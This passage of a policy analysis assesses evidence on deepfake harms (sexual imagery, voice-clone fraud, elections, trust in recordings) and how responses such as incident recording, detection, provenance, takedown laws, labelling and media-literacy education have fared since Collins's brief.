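Most people no longer need special skills to make sexual deepfakes. *Deepfakes on Demand* identifies almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 models the researchers examined in detail, 96% targeted women. (The 2019 figure, also 96%, was the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic.) The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. The download count shows how easy the tools are to get, but it doesn't measure how many images people made or how many victims they harmed.

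Survey data come closer to counting victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. People can report only the images they know about, so the true share may be higher. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the sharing of real intimate images much more than the creation of fake ones.

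According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sexual deepfakes can cause harm even when people recognise them as AI-generated, and abusers increasingly use them against their partners. The report cites a survey of 1,403 British adults in which women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target of deepfake pornography. Schools have also reported that students use "nudify" apps on photographs of classmates, most of them girls.

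This evidence strongly supports the priority Collins gave to individuals. If 2.2% is even roughly right for the countries surveyed, sexual deepfakes are a large-scale harm as well as a severe one.

### Fraud against companies

Collins's confidence in organisations is harder to check. Collins and Ebrahimi recounted how a fraudster used a cloned voice in 2019 to persuade a chief executive to transfer €220,000. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, executives have authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters. The report cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Collins and Ebrahimi anticipated this in 2021, writing that cloned voices were still difficult to make but that better ones could be a "game-changer".

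These frauds show that companies' existing procedures sometimes fail, but not how often, or whether the companies suffered lasting damage. Nobody has reliable statistics, partly because embarrassed victims keep quiet. A large company can probably survive losing a few million, as Collins supposed, but a small one may not. Insurance was also a favourable example, because insurers routinely investigate false claims, while an accounts department may have no comparable routine for a call from someone who sounds like the boss.

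Criminals also use cloned voices to impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. The sums are smaller than in scams against organisations, but families lack an organisation's protections against fraud. Voice cloning therefore belongs at both the individual and organisational levels of Collins's table, and under the tests it would rank as a higher priority at the individual level.

### Elections

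There is less evidence that deepfakes have changed election results. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), a study of images on social media, found that most deepfakes came from accounts with little visibility and reached small audiences. In the United States, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026, which cost just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) reported the project's later estimate of over $137 million for the midterm campaigns, compared with $50,000 in 2024. These totals include ads that use AI only for their visuals, so spending on deepfakes alone was lower.

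Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the AI-generated ads did not sway voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. His victory alone is weak evidence that the deepfakes had no effect. He might have won by more without them, or he might have gained from them, since he ran advertisements attacking his opponent's use of AI.

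Some of the ads are also hard to classify. One from Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated Talarico delivering remarks the real Talarico had made, but with some wording changed and some context missing. It counts as a deepfake under Collins's definition, but a viewer who believed it would have been partly right.

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran AI-detection software on text and images from the campaign websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. The amount of detectable AI content rose significantly, and challengers produced more of it than incumbents. Because this content includes routine AI-written text, the increase doesn't measure how many voters were deceived. The paper also cites earlier research which found that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections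 and the media than to change opinions of one candidate. That would support Collins's greater concern about slow, general effects.

### Trust in recordings

Some experts now consider false denials a bigger problem than fake recordings. Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, argued in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that he worries more about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake than about fakes duping people.

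Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians could keep their support after a scandal by falsely calling the story fake. These denials raised support among voters of different parties and worked better than apologising or staying silent. But the preprint by Schiff and colleagues reports two limits on the danger. The denials worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media.

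The liar's dividend is real, but in these experiments it was smallest for video, where deepfakes caused the most concern. This may not last, since people had better reasons in 2023, when the preprint appeared, than they do now to think that a convincing video was hard to fake. The experiments also measured reactions to particular denials, so they cannot show the effect of years of denials.

A case in Sudan suggests why video and audio still persuade people. Ardol, a political figure, claimed on Twitter that leaked footage was AI-generated and that his opponents could have made it from public samples of the speakers' voices. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), most commenters rejected the claim because they thought AI could not produce the inside jokes and local jargon, so similar denials may become more convincing as people see what AI can do. Commenters also expressed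 less trust and more uncertainty about Ardol's tweet than about a tweet containing an actual deepfake. However, people who comment on a political tweet are not a representative sample.

None of these studies measures the gradual loss of trust that worried Collins. To measure it, researchers would have to survey the same population for years and separate the effect of deepfakes from other causes. That would be difficult in the United States, where Persily thinks people were already losing faith in institutions and AI is making the problem worse. For now, the main argument for giving society the same priority as individuals is that trust would be hard to restore.

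## Which responses to deepfakes did it propose, and how have they fared?

Collins ended the deepfake brief with fifteen possible responses. He offered them as a starting point for research and debate, and expected different fields to need different combinations.

| Group | Response | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Granular assessments | Study the risk separately for each country, economic sector and population group |
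| | Incident recording | Flag deepfakes in records that police, insurers and others already keep, then pool the data |
| Technology | Detection | Keep researching ways to tell fabricated content from authentic content |
| | Provenance | Verify where content came from and whether anyone altered it |
| | Image rights and control | Give people more control over images of themselves, possibly with a right to have them removed |
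| | Digital corroboration | Compare a recording with evidence from independent devices, such as other cameras or car sensors |
| | Secure digital processes | Authenticate the people or devices at each end of a communication |
| | Platform nudges | Change how people and algorithms share content, for example with a prompt before forwarding |
| Law and regulation | Awareness-raising | Teach lawyers, judges and court officials about deepfakes |
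| | Legal guidance | Clarify how existing laws, such as the GDPR, apply |
| | Hard law | Restrict deepfakes where lawmakers can clearly define the harm |
| | Penalties | Make punishments reflect how long online harm lasts |
| | Soft law | Use industry codes, technical standards and platforms' terms of service |
| Society | Education | Teach users to judge content and developers to act responsibly |
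| | Digital governance | Reconsider how the internet works as a whole, including anonymity and business models |

Lawmakers have since made the most progress with narrow bans on sexual deepfakes, and engineers have written provenance standards. Authorities have done much less to count incidents, so it is hard to tell whether the other measures work.

### Incident recording

Collins worried that harm from deepfakes could rise sharply without anyone noticing. He proposed that organisations first flag deepfakes in the records they already keep. An insurer that rejected a claim because of a fabricated photograph would note the reason, and police who recorded harassment with sexual images would note whether the images were fake. Each country would then choose an official body or a trusted charity to collect anonymised data from these sources. Collins wanted a separate reporting system only if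 the pooled data showed that the problem was big enough.

In the United States, the FBI has taken a step like the first one. Its report on internet crime in 2025 counted AI-related complaints for the first time, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million out of nearly $21 billion for all cyber-enabled crime. The category covers AI in general, not just deepfakes, and victims who never realise that a voice was cloned can't mention it. The FBI said that the figures might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

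British police records still lack a usable flag for deepfakes. When a member of parliament asked how many sexual deepfakes the police had recorded in England and Wales, the minister Jones (2026) replied in *Intimate Image Abuse* that the government did not hold this information centrally. The Home Office says police record a crime by the underlying offence, whether or not it involved a deepfake. Greater Manchester Police answered a similar request by searching officers' notes on intimate-image offences for words such as "deepfakes" and "AI Generated", and found two crimes. That count depends as much on how officers write their notes as on how often the crime happens.

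Public incident databases partly fill the gap, but they rely mainly on news coverage. The OECD's monitor lists about 18,500 AI incidents and hazards of all kinds. In the MIT *AI Incident Tracker*, making deepfakes is the most common purpose of the systems involved. Neither database draws on police or insurance files, as the hub Collins described would.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between an incident and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and report it, and the database must pick up the report. Losses compound because an incident must pass all four filters. Suppose a scam advertisement with a celebrity's face has a 0.8 chance of passing each filter, and a fake nude in a school group chat has a 0.5 chance. The database would record 41% of the advertisements (0.8⁴) but only 6% of the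 nudes (0.5⁴).

Recorded incidents also include little testimony from victims. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 child-related AI incidents from three databases, and none includes a child's own account. Incident counts don't show how many people suffered, either. The OECD monitor has one entry for the New York authorities' closure of 12 deepfake pornography sites in September 2026, although the sites had about 1,200 victims.

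*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well news-based counts track actual incidents. It used self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision. Monthly incident counts in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, had a correlation of only 0.12 with reported collisions. When the researchers used each series to classify the risk as rising, stable or falling, the two classifications agreed barely more often than chance. The database also holds 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to September 2025, but there is no compulsory record to compare them with.

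News reports can overstate weak data. In February 2026, Atherton (2026), an editor at the AI Incident Database, wrote that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the *Guardian* attributed a finding of fraud "on an industrial scale" to a "study", which was Atherton's blog post. Atherton himself is careful about incident counts. In his *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2026, he explained that a cluster of cases from Kosovo partly reflected his decision to search the local press.

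Insurers' records might eventually help. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only use AI barely appear so far. News coverage may become a worse guide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that individual incidents may attract less attention as AI becomes routine, so a falling count could reflect only a drop in coverage. This makes Collins's proposal to add a flag to police forms more useful now than in 2019, and it would cost little.

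### Detection

Collins expected an arms race between people who make deepfakes and those who make detectors. Researchers could once spot fake videos by their unrealistic blinking, until developers trained their generators to produce realistic blinking. GANs made this easy, since a developer could add a newly published detection method to the discriminator and train the generator to defeat it.

Collins thought detection worthwhile anyway, because a defence that makes convincing fakes more difficult and expensive may stop all but the most sophisticated attackers. This argument is strongest when every attacker has to spend time and money evading the detector. It is weaker if one skilled developer can do so and give the software away. Collins considered keeping the newest detection methods secret to slow the spread of such software. The Rathenau Instituut's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*,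 a study for the European Parliament, listed the same option but warned that secrecy could also keep the tools from people with legitimate uses for them.

By 2021 the center was more pessimistic. Collins and Ebrahimi called the arms race unwinnable beyond the short term. A contest held by Facebook and its partners had attracted 35,000 entries, but the winning detector was only 65% accurate. They argued that even a detector with 99.9% accuracy would miss many deepfakes, because people uploaded 720,000 hours of video to YouTube every day.

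False alarms could be an even bigger problem. If 1% of those hours were fake and the detector were 99.9% accurate on both fake and genuine video, it would miss about 7 hours of fakes a day but wrongly flag about 713 hours of genuine video. A court can weigh a detector's result against other evidence, but a platform that blocks uploads automatically would silence people who post genuine video. Collins similarly distinguished investigating a fake afterwards from filtering it out beforehand, and he expected filtering to be contentious where the law strongly protects free speech.

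Detectors also do worse on real cases than on laboratory tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source detectors on content that had circulated online in 2024. Their scores on a standard measure of separating real from fake were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Sharing files online makes detection harder because platforms compress them, which removes some of the traces that detectors rely on.

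Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that detection researchers prepared for the wrong threat. She classified 389 papers by the kind of deepfake they addressed. Of these, 276 (71%) dealt with videos of public figures, one with sexual images that people make of classmates, colleagues or acquaintances, and none with live calls. This is partly because researchers can share test videos of politicians but not victims' intimate images. Her keyword search found little from security conferences, so the exact shares are uncertain, but that alone cannot explain such a large imbalance. The imbalance conflicts with the priority Collins gave to harm to individuals.

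Raza also notes that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the documented political deepfakes in the 2024 elections without detection software. They had context that a detector lacks, such as where a politician was that day. This supports Collins's lesser-known proposal for digital corroboration. He warned that the sources must be independent, because someone who controls several security cameras could falsify the footage from all of them.

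### Provenance and the JPEG standard

Provenance systems verify genuine content instead of searching for fakes. In the version that Collins called "trusted hardware", a camera computes a short code, known as a hash, from each picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can later check the signature and recompute the hash, which will no longer match if someone has changed the picture. Editing software can add its own signed entry for each change, so viewers can see the file's history.

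Collins and Ebrahimi gave the example of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), led by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. They stressed that its aim was to inform viewers, not to prevent editing, which people often do for good reasons. Touradj Ebrahimi, an EPFL professor, led the JPEG committee, which sets standards for digital images. The committee worked with C2PA and others on a similar standard and published the first part, JPEG Trust, in 2025.

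This is the closest connection between the center and a working response to deepfakes, but it does not show that the center's advice had any effect. Collins had already described the committee's metadata work as under way in 2019, so the engineers are more likely to have influenced the brief than the reverse.

Provenance records often disappear when people share content. A screenshot doesn't preserve the record. Collins noted that platforms also stripped metadata from files when processing uploads, and this has remained a problem. In October 2025, *Washington Post* reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was artificial, and viewers had to open the description to find out.

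As long as most genuine pictures have no provenance record, a missing record is weak evidence of fakery. A valid record doesn't prove that a picture is genuine either, because someone can point a signing camera at a screen that is playing a deepfake. Provenance is most useful to people who want others to believe them, such as news agencies. A photographer can use a signed original to answer a politician who calls the picture fake, which reduces the liar's dividend for that picture.

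### Secure processes

Collins thought people relied too much on recognising a voice or face. After a fraudster used a cloned voice to order a transfer of company money, Collins suggested that companies authenticate the devices of key staff. The finance director's phone would confirm that a call came from the chief executive's device before the conversation started. Even a perfect imitation of the voice would then be useless unless the fraudster also controlled that device.

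In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call in which, Raza recounts, every other participant was synthetic. Requiring authenticated devices would probably have exposed the fraud, because the fake colleagues could not have joined from company devices. A simpler precaution would be to call a colleague back on a number already on file. Both methods avoid the arms race because they work however good the imitation becomes.

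This response suits companies better than families, but Raza says scams against families are more common than scams against finance workers. She wants researchers to develop software that warns people during a call, for example by comparing the voice with samples from the real speaker. Collins predicted that such comparisons would become less reliable as cloned voices improved, so families may do better to hang up and call the relative themselves.

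### Bans and takedown rights

Collins saw a strong case for legal restrictions where the harm is clear, even if the police would struggle to find the culprits, because laws also show what society will not accept. He thought broad bans would conflict with free speech. He quoted Chesney and Citron, who feared that a complete ban would discourage experiments in history, science, art and education.

Later events largely support this distinction. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Atherton's roundup includes two cases under the Act, against men in New Jersey and Texas who allegedly published deepfake pornography. California tried to restrict deceptive election content more broadly,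 but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down one of its laws for violating the right to free speech.

Collins argued that penalties had not adapted to images that may stay online indefinitely, but offered no solution. Takedown rules suit this harm well because fast removal shortens it, although they cannot reach copies on private devices. The rules also give platforms a reason to remove lawful images. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform risks punishment for ignoring a valid request but is not liable for removing something lawful in good faith.

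Britain has taken similar steps. Jones lists offences for sharing intimate deepfakes, in force since January 2024, and newer ones for creating them or asking someone else to do so. The government has also announced a ban on nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The Crime and Policing Bill would require platforms to remove reported images within a fixed time, according to The Independent's *Reports of image-based sexual abuse rise by 120 per cent* (2026).

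Enforcement is the weak point. Refuge's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* (2026) describes women who went to the police because someone had threatened to share their images. Some officers told them the police could act only after the images were online, although the threat was already a crime.

The EU has gone beyond punishing individual users. The National Law Review reports that the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans nudification apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse from 2 December 2026. Regulators can act against a company that sells such an app in Europe, but they will find it much harder to stop someone from running an already downloaded free model at home.

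Collins also asked whether people could have copyright-like rights over their own image. He suggested that platforms might blur every face until the person agreed to show it, though he admitted this would be hard to reconcile with free expression. Proposals made in 2025 were more modest. Denmark's government proposed changing copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. In the United States, members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. Because such rights would cover more than sexual images, they would need exceptions that a ban limited to those images can mostly do without.

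### Labels and platform rules

Lawmakers can require labels on deepfakes instead of banning them. Collins thought the idea worth considering, but expected skilled and malicious users to ignore the requirement. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that supply generative systems to add machine-readable marks to the output, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although the July amendment gave suppliers of existing systems a few more months to add the marks. Artistic and satirical works need only a discreet notice. The disclosure duty does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate.

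Abraham and colleagues tried to measure whether such policies work. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, they found that reported risk fell after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but not after broad frameworks such as the AI Act. They conclude that rules work when they reach the platforms where fakes spread. The evidence for both findings is weak. The database contained very few deepfake incidents before 2023, so the apparent effect of TikTok's policy is based on a handful of cases. The data also end in September 2025, before the Act's labelling duties applied.

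There is little evidence that the center influenced these laws. When Collins wrote, Virginia had already banned sexual deepfakes, and a bill to require labels was already before Congress. The Rathenau Instituut's study is a more plausible influence on the AI Act, since the European Parliament commissioned it. The study noted that the Commission's proposal required only users to label deepfakes, and it suggested extending that duty to the makers of the tools. The final Act did so, though this doesn't prove that the study caused the change.

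In Petersen's 2021 EPFL interview, *Deepfakes challenge to trust and truth*, Collins said that policymakers could take time to understand a technology but then move quite quickly. The American and European bans came six and seven years after his brief, which was quick for legislation but slow compared with the technology.

### Education

Collins supported teaching people to judge digital content but doubted this would be enough. Content often spreads because it provokes emotion, and people may see too much of it to check. Correcting a falsehood can also spread it further. He also warned that teaching scepticism could make people distrust everything, unless they also learned to confirm information with trustworthy sources.

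Experiments support the warning. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warnings about deepfakes did not help people identify manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to disbelieve any political video, including real ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true information as well as false.

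Even a small loss of belief in true information can matter, because people usually see more true information than false. If someone reads 95 true stories and 5 false ones, a media-literacy tip that lowers the chance of believing a false story by 10 percentage points and a true one by 3 will lead them to believe, on average, 0.5 fewer false stories and 2.85 fewer true ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each false belief would do.

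Better teaching may avoid this trade-off. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments and found that training, on average, improved people's ability to tell true from false. Courses with several sessions worked better than single sessions. That fits Collins's view that critical thinking needs more than a warning, though most of these experiments concerned misinformation in general, not deepfakes. Checking a video's source will also remain useful when people can no longer see flaws in it.
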